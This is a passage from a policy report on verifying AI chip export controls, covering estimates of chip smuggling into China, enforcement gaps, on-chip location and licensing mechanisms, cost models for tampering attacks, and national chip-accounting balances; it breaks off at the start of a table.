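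| False labels on chips in New Jersey | More than $30 million seized | Two people charged in separate schemes | Covering Katy News |
| Route through Thailand | Millions of dollars' worth sought | Three people charged | MCAC |
| Servers shipped from Taiwan | 74 of 130 servers allegedly reached China | Nine people indicted in Taiwan | EconoTimes |

Public records also show signs of smuggling that no court has dealt with. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments in trade data, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

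At $500,000 for 16 H100s, those shipments would amount to about 430 chips, a tiny fraction of Epoch AI's estimate. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because it counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly. The search was more useful for identifying routes than for measuring volume.

### How much nobody sees

Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimate excludes computing rented abroad. Epoch AI reached it in two ways, by estimating how many chips leave legitimate supply chains and how many turn up for sale in China.

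The diversion method starts from public allegations that add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, of which Supermicro and Megaspeed account for roughly 90%. Epoch AI first reduces this total, because some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have reached China. It then raises the total to allow for undetected smuggling, which gives a median estimate of about 530,000.

The detection rate influences this figure most, and Epoch AI has no direct evidence for it. If a quarter of smuggled chips are detected, the total is four times the known number; if a tenth are, it is ten times. The report's main text gives a median of 25% and a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, but one of its notes gives a median of 24.5% and an interval of 10% to 60%. The discrepancy hardly affects the central estimate, but it matters at the optimistic end, where the number of undetected chips would be a quarter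 of the known number if 80% are detected and two-thirds of it if 60% are.

Epoch AI bases its median estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). It argues that smugglers are easier to detect than to intercept, because the records of one captured smuggler can expose years of earlier deals. This is plausible for a broker who sells repeatedly, but less convincing for a firm that makes only one large purchase.

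The resale method multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI assumes that there were between 38 and 150 vendors in 2024 and that, for most of the period, each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then scales up the result because some buyers arrange their own imports, assuming that vendors handle about 82% of smuggled chips. This gives a median of about 700,000, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

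The two results are close, which is mildly reassuring, but intervals this wide would overlap even if one method were off by a factor of two or three. Epoch AI averages the two sets of simulated results and acknowledges that doing so raises the median and narrows the interval.

Other estimates are similar but not independent. CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a plausible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI modeled its resale method on that work. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. If CNAS misjudged the number of vendors or their sales, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

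Chip accounting, as a verification layer, needs to catch evaders before they finish their project. Even an accurate detection rate would overstate how well it does this, because the rate would also count those caught later. The Supermicro shipments of spring 2025 became public in an indictment ten months later. A 100-day training run that began on those chips in June 2025 would have ended in September. Epoch AI notes that the authorities had put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before the indictment. The hold may have kept later servers out of China, but it did not affect those already there.

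### Better methods or more inspectors?

There is good evidence that enforcement was under-resourced. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while the annual budget for enforcing all American export controls was $55 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security as a whole had $191 million, and CNAS urged Congress to grant the $313 million that the White House had requested. C4ADS found its 50 shipments by reading trade data, which suggests that investigators with more time could have found many of them too.

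Slow decisions may have mattered as much as money. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, in a November letter, accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings. The department says that it identified the suspicious activity through its own monitoring and acted on it, and that penalties across export-control cases have risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration.

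More inspectors would probably have helped with Megaspeed, where the gap in the count was large and the follow-up took more than a year. They would have helped less in the alleged Supermicro scheme. The manufacturer audited its customer and the Commerce Department visited, but the audit depended on staff whose employer profited from the sale. It also apparently didn't test whether the servers worked, so a second team using the same procedure might have counted the same non-working copies.

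Such faults are fairly easy to fix. A seller can compare each order with the buyer's power supply. An auditor independent of the seller can choose a few servers at random and watch them run. Chips that report their own location could repeat part of this check after the auditor leaves, if their owners can't defeat the function.

Making smuggling unprofitable is harder. Epoch AI estimates that resale prices in China are 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A smuggler with no costs beyond the goods themselves would break even if the authorities seized a third of them at the lower price, or half at the higher one. Few enforcement agencies intercept that much. Smugglers also risk fines and prison, and CNAS thinks that several of the cases from 2024 could each have brought penalties of more than $200 million. But a shell company without assets can't pay such a penalty. It is more likely to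 deter an established firm, which has a business to lose and executives the police can find.

### Renting instead of buying

A private evader can avoid most of these steps by renting chips. Cantwell's letter cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in overseas data centers, a practice that the November remote-access rule now restricts. Smuggling estimates never include rented chips, and an inspector who counts them will find none missing.

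But renting is easier to stop than smuggling. Rented chips stay with an operator who knows how many each customer uses and for how long, and who can cut a customer off at once. If the authorities find smuggled chips abroad, they may never recover them.

The remote-access rule relies on what operators know about their customers. According to National Law Review, suppliers are expected to keep records of how a data center checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them, so suppliers can't claim they didn't know. The rule also covers access through an intermediary. Suppliers must warn each data center that a later change of use may need a license.

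The operator has to find out who controls a customer, and Megaspeed's history suggests how hard that can be. It began as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer. In March 2023 all its shares went to a company in the British Virgin Islands, and by November they belonged to an entity owned by a Singaporean businessman, the Los Angeles Times reports. C4ADS examined the ownership and could say only that those ultimately behind it "may have ties" to China, and a data center's sales department is unlikely to find out more.

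Some operators may also take part in the smuggling. In one route that CNAS modeled, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, buy chips through it and send only some of them on to China. The company can then show inspectors a working data center and genuine customers. Its checks on those customers don't detect the chips it has already resold.

A customer can also divide its use among providers. The rule's limit of about 750 H100s applies to the combined total of linked data centers, meaning those that share computing resources or workloads. To stay within it, the illustrative evader would have to spread its 30,000 H100s over forty separate data centers and still get them to work together. It is unclear from the published summaries whether one customer's project would make forty unrelated data centers "linked". In practice, each operator sees only its own share, so somebody would have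 to combine the operators' records to notice the total.

Dividing the order among forty operators gives the verifier more chances to detect the evader. Suppose each operator has a 5% chance of recognizing a disguised customer. If the forty checks are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%. If every operator relies on the same false ownership record, the chance stays near 5%. If the operator who recognizes the customer only cancels the contract, the evader loses just a fortieth of its chips. The gain therefore depends on operators reporting what they find to someone who can warn the others, which is a strong reason for a common register of large customers.

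Knowing who a customer is may not be enough either. According to The Vanguard USA, the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products. To apply that exemption, an operator also has to know what the customer runs. Even if a contract mentions product recommendations, the chips could be used to train something else.

The same rule also tries to close the Southeast Asian shipping routes by requiring new licenses. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates now need a license too, except for transactions among preapproved parties. A license requirement lets an official who earns no commission refuse a shipment before the chips leave. The requirement would have applied to the buyer in the Supermicro case if that company was in Thailand, as Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator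 pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports. But the official would have received the buyer's documents, which prosecutors say were false.

Transit countries can add their own checks. The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* reports that Malaysia has required permits since July 2025 for moving high-performance American AI chips, even when they only pass through the country. Smugglers may respond by changing routes. C4ADS identified India as one of three transit countries. India is not among the countries the November rule added, although the Secretary of Commerce can designate more, according to A&O Shearman.

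## How much do tamper-resistant chips add against each kind of evader?

Tamper-resistant chips would help most against smugglers with small orders, who couldn't recover the cost of breaking the protection. They would help less against an evader with tens of thousands of chips, and least against a state that doesn't need the attack to pay for itself. How much they help depends heavily on how cheaply an evader can repeat an attack on each additional chip, and no good public estimate of that cost exists.

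An on-chip mechanism is useful because it keeps working after the auditor leaves. In the alleged Supermicro scheme, servers reached China in the spring of 2025, and the company's auditors visited the buyer in August. A daily check on the chips could have shown within days that they had stopped responding, and non-working copies could not have responded in their place.

### How the mechanisms work

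Secure boot controls what a chip runs when it starts. The manufacturer signs the firmware, the basic software that operates the chip, with a secret key. The chip checks the signature and won't start firmware that fails, so an owner can't simply install a version with the reporting functions removed. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 already has this feature, with keys fused into the chip at the factory.

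In attestation, a chip measures its own firmware and settings and signs the result with a private key that is supposed never to leave it. If the signature is valid and the measurements match the manufacturer's reference values, the verifier knows that a genuine chip is running known firmware, but not who owns the chip or what it is working on. To prove what the chip is working on, the owner would have to run the whole job inside a protected environment. A large training run uses thousands of chips, and Ansari reports that Nvidia's protected environment for the H100 didn't yet support jobs spread over several.

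An expiring license is a signed permission for a chip to run for a set time or do a set amount of computing. When the license runs out, the chip slows down or stops until an authority renews it. In one design that Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance, so the illustrative 30,000 accelerators would do the work of 300. Licensing removes most of a smuggled chip's value even if nobody finds the chip, so it is the most powerful of these mechanisms against smugglers and also the one they would gain most from breaking.

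A location check limits how far a chip can be from a trusted server at a known place. The server sends a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the round trip. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 1 millisecond or less, the chip is at most 150 km away. Signals in optical fiber are about a third slower, which would put the limit nearer 100 km, but a careful verifier uses 150 km because it can't be sure what the signal traveled through.

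A chip's owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than distance allows, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near. A slow reply proves very little, because a busy network also causes delays. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in Shenzhen would need at least about 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur. If a chip registered in Malaysia consistently takes at least that long, someone should check its location in person.

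Satellite positioning is more precise in principle, but its signals don't penetrate data center walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the research group IAPS, also finds that signal delay is the most promising method.

The system is also cheap. Ansari cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years to set it up and maintain it, with several dozen trusted servers. Transformer gives a higher estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 400 H100s.

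### What exists today

| Mechanism | What it shows or does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Keeps a chip from starting firmware its maker didn't sign | In products, including the H100 |
| Attestation | Shows that a genuine chip is running known firmware | In products; Nvidia's monitoring service offers it on its two newest generations |
| Location check by signal delay | Shows that a chip is within some distance of a server | Demonstrated on H100s; Nvidia has announced a tracking requirement with no start date |
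| Expiring license | Stops or slows a chip without current permission | Only designed for accelerators, though Intel sells a comparable way of unlocking processor features |
| Sealed enclosure with its own monitoring processor | Records and limits what a chip does | Only designed |

Fleet Intelligence, a free service that Nvidia introduced in 2025, is the nearest thing to a large pilot. It is mainly a maintenance tool. The owner installs a small program on each server to report temperatures, errors and power use. The program also collects signed measurements from the chips and sends them to an Nvidia service, which compares them with the expected values daily or on demand. Nvidia says the program is read-only, so it can report a problem but can't disable a chip.

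PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*, citing Reuters, describes a software option that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia's technical description doesn't explain how the service checks location.

On November 30, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out accelerators) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence service. By Nvidia's count, the service covers more than 100,000 data-center chips (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), which would be roughly half a percent of the frontier AI chips that Epoch AI has counted worldwide. One supplier with a hub in Malaysia told Martin that his company would gladly adopt the service if it helped customers get their chips approved.

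The announcement gave no start date or list of chip models, and it didn't say what happens to an operator that declines, as Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* also found no penalties. The requirement applies only to neoclouds. The buyer in the Supermicro case allegedly claimed that it would use the servers itself, and a front company that makes the same claim might not count as a neocloud.

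Older chips are another gap. Fleet Intelligence monitors the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but offers attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. An evader seeking the illustrative 30,000 H100-class accelerators could therefore choose actual H100s and avoid attestation, the strongest part of the service.

Location checks also can't detect a forbidden customer who rents chips over the internet, because the chips stay where they are and pass every check. Voltgrid News reports at third hand an assessment by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that signal delay is accurate to about 20 miles at best and can't show who is using a chip. That is accurate enough to detect that servers have left Malaysia, but not that a forbidden customer is renting them there.

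### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some of this law, but Congress had not yet passed it as of early December. The House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*, and Eastland reports that the text had changed very little when congressional leaders cleared it for the defense bill.

The bill may not require chips to do anything new. Besides location checks and site audits, the Commerce Department could accept "company attestations", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These are statements by firms, not the signed reports that chips produce, and the alleged smuggling schemes already included many such statements.

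The bill's reporting rule could matter more. The version Rehman quotes would require companies to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security when there is evidence of tampering, or when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be after a reasonable time for repairs. A company would then have to explain why a chip had stopped responding. Megaspeed's 50,000 missing processors, for instance, might have been in storage, and under such a rule their owner would presumably have had to show where.

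Stronger mechanisms would come much later, if at all. The March text gives the department two years to assess them, then up to two more years in which it "may" require them. If the bill becomes law this month, a requirement might not come until the end of 2030.

In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America, which takes the story from MIT Technology Review, notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't confirm his account. Nvidia later decided to require its own tool, which makes it hard to maintain that tracking is infeasible, at least for simple location checks on new chips.

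Another objection is that tracking features could create security weaknesses, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues. That is a reasonable worry about any added function, but a timed reply needs much less access to a chip than a remote off-switch does. The bill's supporters at the CAIS Action Fund say in *The Chip Security Act* that it "explicitly forbids" off-switches. However, the clause they quote from an earlier text says only that the bill may not be read as requiring one, which would leave manufacturers free to add them.

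### When an attack pays

Suppose that breaking a chip's protection has a fixed cost F, for research, equipment and specialists, and a further cost c for each chip. Let v be the value of an unrestricted chip to the evader, and assume that a restricted chip is worth nothing. An attack on N chips brings in Nv and costs F + Nc, so it pays when

N > F/(v − c)

Suppose the fixed cost of unlocking chips (F) is $100 million, the additional cost per chip (c) is $5,000, and the value of each unlocked chip (v) is $30,000. The break-even point is then 4,000 chips. These figures, like all the others in this model, are illustrative. A smuggler with 500 chips would spend $102.5 million to unlock chips worth $15 million, and so presumably wouldn't try. An evader with 30,000 chips would spend $250 million to unlock chips worth $900 million.

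| Illustrative case | Fixed cost | Cost per chip | Break-even | Result for 30,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $100 million | $5,000 | 4,000 chips | Gain of $650 million |
| Much harder to develop | $800 million | $5,000 | 32,000 chips | Loss of $50 million |
| Much harder to repeat | $100 million | $28,000 | 50,000 chips | Loss of $40 million |
| Cheap to develop and repeat | $1 million | $1,000 | 35 chips | Gain of $869 million |

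A chip designer can deter a large evader by raising either the fixed cost of an attack or the cost per chip, but raising the cost per chip is more reliable. The fixed cost is spread over all the chips the evader attacks, so it matters less as their number grows. But if attacking each chip costs more than the chip is worth, the attack isn't worthwhile at any scale. This is why Ansari thinks states won't alter thousands of chips one at a time in a laboratory.

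The value v depends on who the evader is. A smuggler who has to buy the chips gains only the markup, which would be $15,000 to $30,000 on a $30,000 chip by Epoch AI's estimates of resale prices in China. At a $15,000 markup, the break-even point rises from 4,000 chips to 10,000, which deters more smugglers but not one with 30,000 chips.

The assumption that a restricted chip is worth nothing holds for licenses and off-switches, but not for a chip that only reports its location, because that chip keeps computing in the wrong country. Its new owner may see no need to tamper with it and may accept that the verifier will notice. The protection then depends on how the verifier responds, and a shell company that has already shipped its one big order has little to lose from that response.

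### Why a state may accept a loss

In the second row of the table, the evader loses $50 million. That would probably deter a firm. It might not deter a government, since $50 million is only about 5% of what the illustrative order costs, and governments don't expect secret programs to make a profit. Market price is also a poor measure of what the chips are worth to a government that can't legally buy them.

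The government may also have already paid the fixed cost, for instance by studying the same chip for espionage or by attacking an earlier shipment. Then F = 0, and the attack is worthwhile for any number of chips as long as c is less than v.

The same reasoning applies to private evaders if somebody else pays the fixed cost. A small smuggler is safely deterred only if he has to develop the attack himself. Ten smugglers with 500 chips each have 5,000 in total, which is above the base-case break-even point, so a specialist who served all ten could make money. A government's attack might also leak, or the government might give it to smugglers who supply its industry. If researchers publish a cheap method, even 35 chips could be enough to justify an attack.

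### How strong is the protection on today's chips?

Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken commercial hardware protections. Ansari lists published attacks on SGX, which Intel designed to shield code and data even from the machine's owner. In October 2025, a team that included researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced TEE.fail, which uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to attack comparable protections in recent Intel and AMD server processors. The team reported that the attack could also undermine the attestation of Nvidia's protected environment, which relies partly on the server's main processor. In January 2026, researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany disclosed StackWarp, a weakness in how AMD processors isolate protected virtual machines.

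These results don't give a value for c. A demonstration on one or two machines doesn't show how hard it would be to unlock 30,000 accelerators, the cost of equipment leaves out years of expert work, and manufacturers can fix some flaws with an update. The attacks that needed physical access also broke protections that typically aren't designed to resist such attacks, as CNAS had warned. Cloud companies bought these features to protect customers' data from other customers and remote intruders, and a RAND report that Ansari quotes says the H100's features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

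Still, the results suggest that a fixed cost of $100 million is too high an estimate for chips on sale today. A verifier would do better to assume that a well-funded private evader can develop an attack, and to ask how hard the attack would be to repeat.

Location checks depend on the chip's key staying secret, because the server can establish only that something holding the key is nearby. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract the key. They propose that the server instead recognize each chip by small physical peculiarities of its hardware. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. A verifier would need it to work on many thousands of chips of the same model, including chips aged by years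 of heavy use.

### Leaving evidence instead of preventing the attack

If a determined state can break any chip it holds, a verifier can fall back on Ansari's standard for states, that an attack should leave traces. A tamper-evident chip can meet this standard even if the attack succeeds, as long as inspectors can recognize the damage later, for instance by cutting open sample chips or noticing that the registry no longer matches the hardware.

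This changes the evader's calculation by adding a cost that the formula left out. Let p be the chance that inspectors expose the attack and L the resulting loss, through sanctions or the collapse of an agreement. The attack now pays when

N > (F + pL)/(v − c)

With a 30% chance of exposure and a loss (L) of $5 billion, the break-even point in the base case rises from 4,000 chips to 64,000, so even the evader with 30,000 chips would lose money. These figures are illustrative, and the loss is almost impossible to estimate for a government that may care more about its AI program than about trade. Still, the model shows why evidence can deter a state that could easily pay for the laboratory work. Evidence has much less effect on a shell company because its L is close to zero.

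Inspections can be affordable even if the traces of tampering are hard to see, because random sampling works for altered chips as it does for missing ones. If a state has altered 30,000 of its 1,000,000 declared chips, and a laboratory recognizes an altered chip only one time in five, testing 500 chips has about a 95% chance of revealing the violation. The tests might destroy all 500, which would cost about $16 million if they were H100s. These numbers are also illustrative, and they assume that the laboratory's errors are independent.

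The method has two larger gaps. Inspectors can examine only the chips they can get hold of, which excludes chips that have been smuggled or that a state has moved to an undeclared site. For those chips, inspectors have only a registry entry with nothing to match it. A weakness planted during design or manufacture is even harder to detect, because an altered chip would look exactly like the others. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning a chip's physical layout and comparing it with the design files, but they list this as an unsolved problem.

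### Devices that don't trust the chip

A state might also reject on-chip mechanisms because its rival may have built them. Transformer reports that Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's processors in 2025, after American lawmakers proposed tracking the chips. Fleet Intelligence would do little to reassure them, because an American company owns the service that checks the signed reports. American officials would have equally little reason to believe reports from Chinese chips.

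Baker and colleagues would address this problem with network taps and power sensors, which are among their six layers. Both sides could vet these devices before installation, and some versions would work with accelerators already in use. An owner who had broken every protection on his chips would still have to send data between them and draw power. To train a secret model on the illustrative 30,000 accelerators, he would have to make the traffic and power use look like those of the declared work.

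Analyzing the data is the hard part. Nobody has yet shown how to use traffic from network taps to confirm that a cluster ran only the work its owner claimed. Power sensors are simpler, but the verifier has to know how much computing a job should take, and the owner might make the declared code deliberately inefficient. Both approaches also need small trusted clusters where the two sides can rerun parts of the work without exposing the owner's secrets. The strongest taps would require redesigned hardware next to the chip.

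### Sealed enclosures

The most ambitious proposal is FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee), by the hardware-security researcher James Petrie and colleagues. It places a second chip, the "guarantee processor," in a sealed enclosure with the accelerator. This processor monitors the instructions and data entering and leaving the accelerator, counts the computation done and produces signed records of it. It can also enforce a license. If sensors detect someone opening the enclosure, the system erases its keys and can permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses. Ansari adds that FlexHEG's inventors want to build it around open-source security designs so that a suspicious government could check the logic.

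In the cost model, the enclosure ruins some of the chips that an evader attacks. If half are lost, the average attacked chip is worth $15,000 instead of $30,000, and the break-even point in the base case rises from 4,000 chips to 10,000. An evader with 30,000 chips would still profit unless the enclosure ruined about 72% of them. These figures are again all illustrative. Failure rates that high are plausible for a first attempt, but a patient attacker can practice on a few hundred chips before attacking the rest.

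A single hardened enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of small locks scattered across the chip, an alternative Petrie has also worked on. Ansari thinks those locks would be too tight a fit once they include proper defenses. But the enclosure is also a single point of failure, and nobody has published an estimate of how much routing everything through a second processor would slow the chip. Petrie and colleagues say they are confident that some version is feasible, but concede that early versions may compromise on security and that a high standard of physical protection could take several years.

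A license that can switch off chips also raises the question of who controls it, since few governments would give a rival the power to shut down their data centers. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring approval from all or most of a group of governments, and Baker and colleagues also want several parties to approve any enforcement. Requiring joint approval would reassure countries that import chips, but it would also make it harder to act against a member that had broken the rules, especially if every government in the group had a veto.

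### Chips without the mechanism

These protections cover only chips made with them. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take leading chip companies 18 months to four years to develop, followed by another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. A program that began now would therefore reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, an evader could look for older accelerators, which would be less efficient but still usable.

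Firmware updates can bring the simplest functions to existing chips sooner than new hardware could. Nvidia could add location checks this way because the chips already have the communication hardware, according to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. But owners have to install the update, and people holding smuggled chips are unlikely to. Epoch AI thinks 660,000 H100-equivalents had already been smuggled into China. A state that makes its own accelerators can leave the mechanism out.

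## What is left of chip accounting when a state makes its own chips?

Chip accounting can still put a rough ceiling on how many accelerators a chip-making state has, but it can't show that none are missing. The state controls its factories' production records, so outsiders must estimate the total. They base the ceiling mostly on how much machinery and memory foreign suppliers have sold to the state. China still relies on these suppliers, although Huawei's expected 2026 production rate would cover the illustrative order of 30,000 H100-equivalents in less than two weeks.

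### When one government keeps all the records

Sales records are useful when the seller, the buyer and the registry have different interests, because a lie by one will probably conflict with the others' records. For example, a mismatch between records put Megaspeed under suspicion. A government that controls the factory, its customers and the registry can make all the records match, so a verifier's failure to find a discrepancy is very weak evidence of honesty.

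A case involving Huawei shows why the factory's location matters. In 2024, researchers found that TSMC had made a die (the bare piece of silicon that does the computing) inside one of Huawei's AI processors, despite an American export ban on Huawei. TSMC had made nearly three million of these dies for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm, which diverted them to Huawei. This account comes from a 2026 report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, which wants tighter export controls. Once researchers had found the die, TSMC could look up the orders in its records. If SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had made the dies, those records would also have been in China.

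Beijing would have a similar problem checking the United States. American companies also get most of their accelerators from TSMC, so many of the records are outside Washington's direct control. But Chinese officials may doubt that anyone in Taiwan would report an American violation to them.

### The balance and its error

A verifier that can't trust the sales records can still check whether the totals add up. For a whole country over one year, it would test whether

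opening stock + production + imports − exports − retired chips = chips found at declared sites

The table gives an example. All its numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Accelerators | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 2,000,000 | 5%, or 100,000 |
| Production | + 1,000,000 | 3%, or 30,000 |
| Imports | + 300,000 | 2%, or 6,000 |
| Exports | − 50,000 | 2%, or 1,000 |
| Retired chips | − 150,000 | 20%, or 30,000 |
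| Chips that should be at declared sites | 3,100,000 | About 109,000 |

The total margin is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, which is correct if the errors are independent. If they were all in the same direction, the total margin would be 167,000.

Now suppose the state makes 1,000,000 accelerators, hides 30,000 and reports production of 970,000. The declared figures imply 3,070,000 chips at declared sites, and inspectors find exactly that many. The balance closes because the state chose the production figure to make it close. To detect the hidden chips, the verifier needs its own estimate of production, and if that estimate is accurate only to within 3%, the missing 30,000 fall within the margin of error.

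The state could still be caught. Suppose 3% is a 95% margin of error and the verifier raises the alarm whenever reported production falls more than 30,000 below its estimate. A state that hides exactly 30,000 would set off the alarm about half the time. To catch it 95% of the time without more false alarms, the verifier would have to know production to within about 1.6%.

But a state could instead hide 6,000 accelerators a year for five years. If the verifier's errors are independent from year to year, its margin of error on five years of production is about 67,000, more than twice the 30,000 hidden by then. If it makes the same mistake every year, the margin grows to 150,000. These figures are illustrative as well.

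### Yield, old stock and scrap

Production is hard to estimate because many dies don't work. A factory prints them in large numbers on wafers, thin discs of silicon, and the share that works is called the yield. Suppose a factory prints enough dies for 2,000,000 accelerators and reports a yield of 50%. If the true yield is 51.5%, it has 30,000 more accelerators than it reports. Inspectors could count every wafer correctly and still miss them. (These numbers are illustrative.)

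Outsiders rarely know yields that precisely. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports a yield of about 20% to 30% for the newest high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from CXMT, China's biggest maker of memory chips. HBM is a stack of memory chips that sits next to the processor and feeds it data. If a batch of material would supply 1,000,000 accelerators at a 25% yield, it would supply 800,000 at 20% and 1,200,000 at 30%. Yields tend to improve with practice, so even an honestly reported figure goes out of date.

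Unfinished chips add to the problem. SMIC takes around eight months to turn a wafer into finished Huawei Ascend accelerators, according to JP Morgan estimates cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. TSMC takes about three months for comparable chips. At eight months, a factory finishing 1,000,000 accelerators a year (an illustrative number) would have about 670,000 in progress at any time, and the balance has to include them.

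The opening stock may be the least certain figure. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies made by TSMC, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. In a comparison of Huawei with Nvidia, Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms had also stored about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls on it took effect.

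Epoch AI estimated how much of this memory was left at the start of 2026 by assuming that Huawei had received 80% of it and subtracting what the company's earlier production would have used. The remainder was enough for 280,000 of Huawei's 910C accelerators. If Huawei had received 90%, there would have been enough left for 410,000. This ten-point change in one assumption adds 130,000 accelerators to the estimate, more than four times the illustrative order.

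False reports of scrapped chips widen the error too. Suppose the state reports scrapping 150,000 chips, but a fifth of them still work. Another 30,000 working chips then drop out of the balance. This gap is easier to close than the others, because the chips are at declared sites when their owners retire them. Inspectors can test a sample and watch the owner destroy the rest.

### Which states can make accelerators

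Taiwan is by far the most important chip producer. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory, and that no alternative offers comparable scale or yield. South Korea and the United States also have advanced factories. China comes closest to having the whole production chain at home, but its chips are weaker and it uses a good deal of foreign equipment.

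| | Processor dies | Lithography machines | High-bandwidth memory | Packaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | TSMC, which makes almost all advanced ones | Dutch | South Korean and American suppliers | TSMC |
| South Korea | Samsung, on a smaller scale | Dutch | SK Hynix and Samsung | Some at home |
| United States | Intel and a TSMC plant in Arizona | Dutch | Micron and South Korean suppliers | Mostly TSMC |
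| China | SMIC, with an older process | Older foreign machines | Foreign stock, smuggled supplies and some domestic output | Chinese firms |

Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, so SMIC uses an older type and prints the finest patterns in several passes. Epoch AI says this gives SMIC's best process about half the transistor density of the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips.

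China has bought as much of the less restricted machinery as it can. The House committee says China spent $38 billion on products and services from the big foreign equipment makers in 2024. Packaging is less of a problem for China, and Epoch AI considers it a strength of Chinese industry.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main bottleneck. Only about 240,000 of the Huawei accelerators that Epoch AI expects for 2026 would use Chinese-made HBM. Another 510,000 would need foreign HBM, either stockpiled or smuggled. The remaining 750,000 are 950PRs, which Epoch AI thinks use slower memory that Chinese firms can make.

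Tom's Hardware disagrees on that last point, reporting that a card built around the 950PR carries 112 gigabytes of HBM, that no Chinese manufacturer can yet make HBM in volume, and that Huawei doesn't say who supplies it. If that is right, the memory for half of Huawei's output comes from an unnamed source. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 may also be too high, because it assumes some HBM from XMC, a smaller Chinese firm whose production nobody has confirmed.

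### China's output and imports

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026. They would supply about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of what Nvidia will produce. Other figures differ, some by a lot, because they count different things.

The House committee cites an estimate by US officials that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI puts that year's production at 800,000. Part of the difference may be the stockpiled TSMC dies that Huawei assembled into accelerators, since no Chinese factory had made them.

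Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025) reported a plan for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, a figure that includes dies already in stock and allows for Huawei's own yield estimates. Since each 910C contains two dies, that could mean as few as 800,000 accelerators.

Market researchers also disagree about total shipments in China. The research firm IDC counted about 2 million accelerators shipped there in the first half of 2026, according to *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (Baptista and Pan, 2026). IDC expects shipments to grow 19% this year. TrendForce, another firm, forecasts growth of 83% to 5 million, according to Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026). TrendForce counts "high-end" chips, which may explain some of the difference.

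| Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
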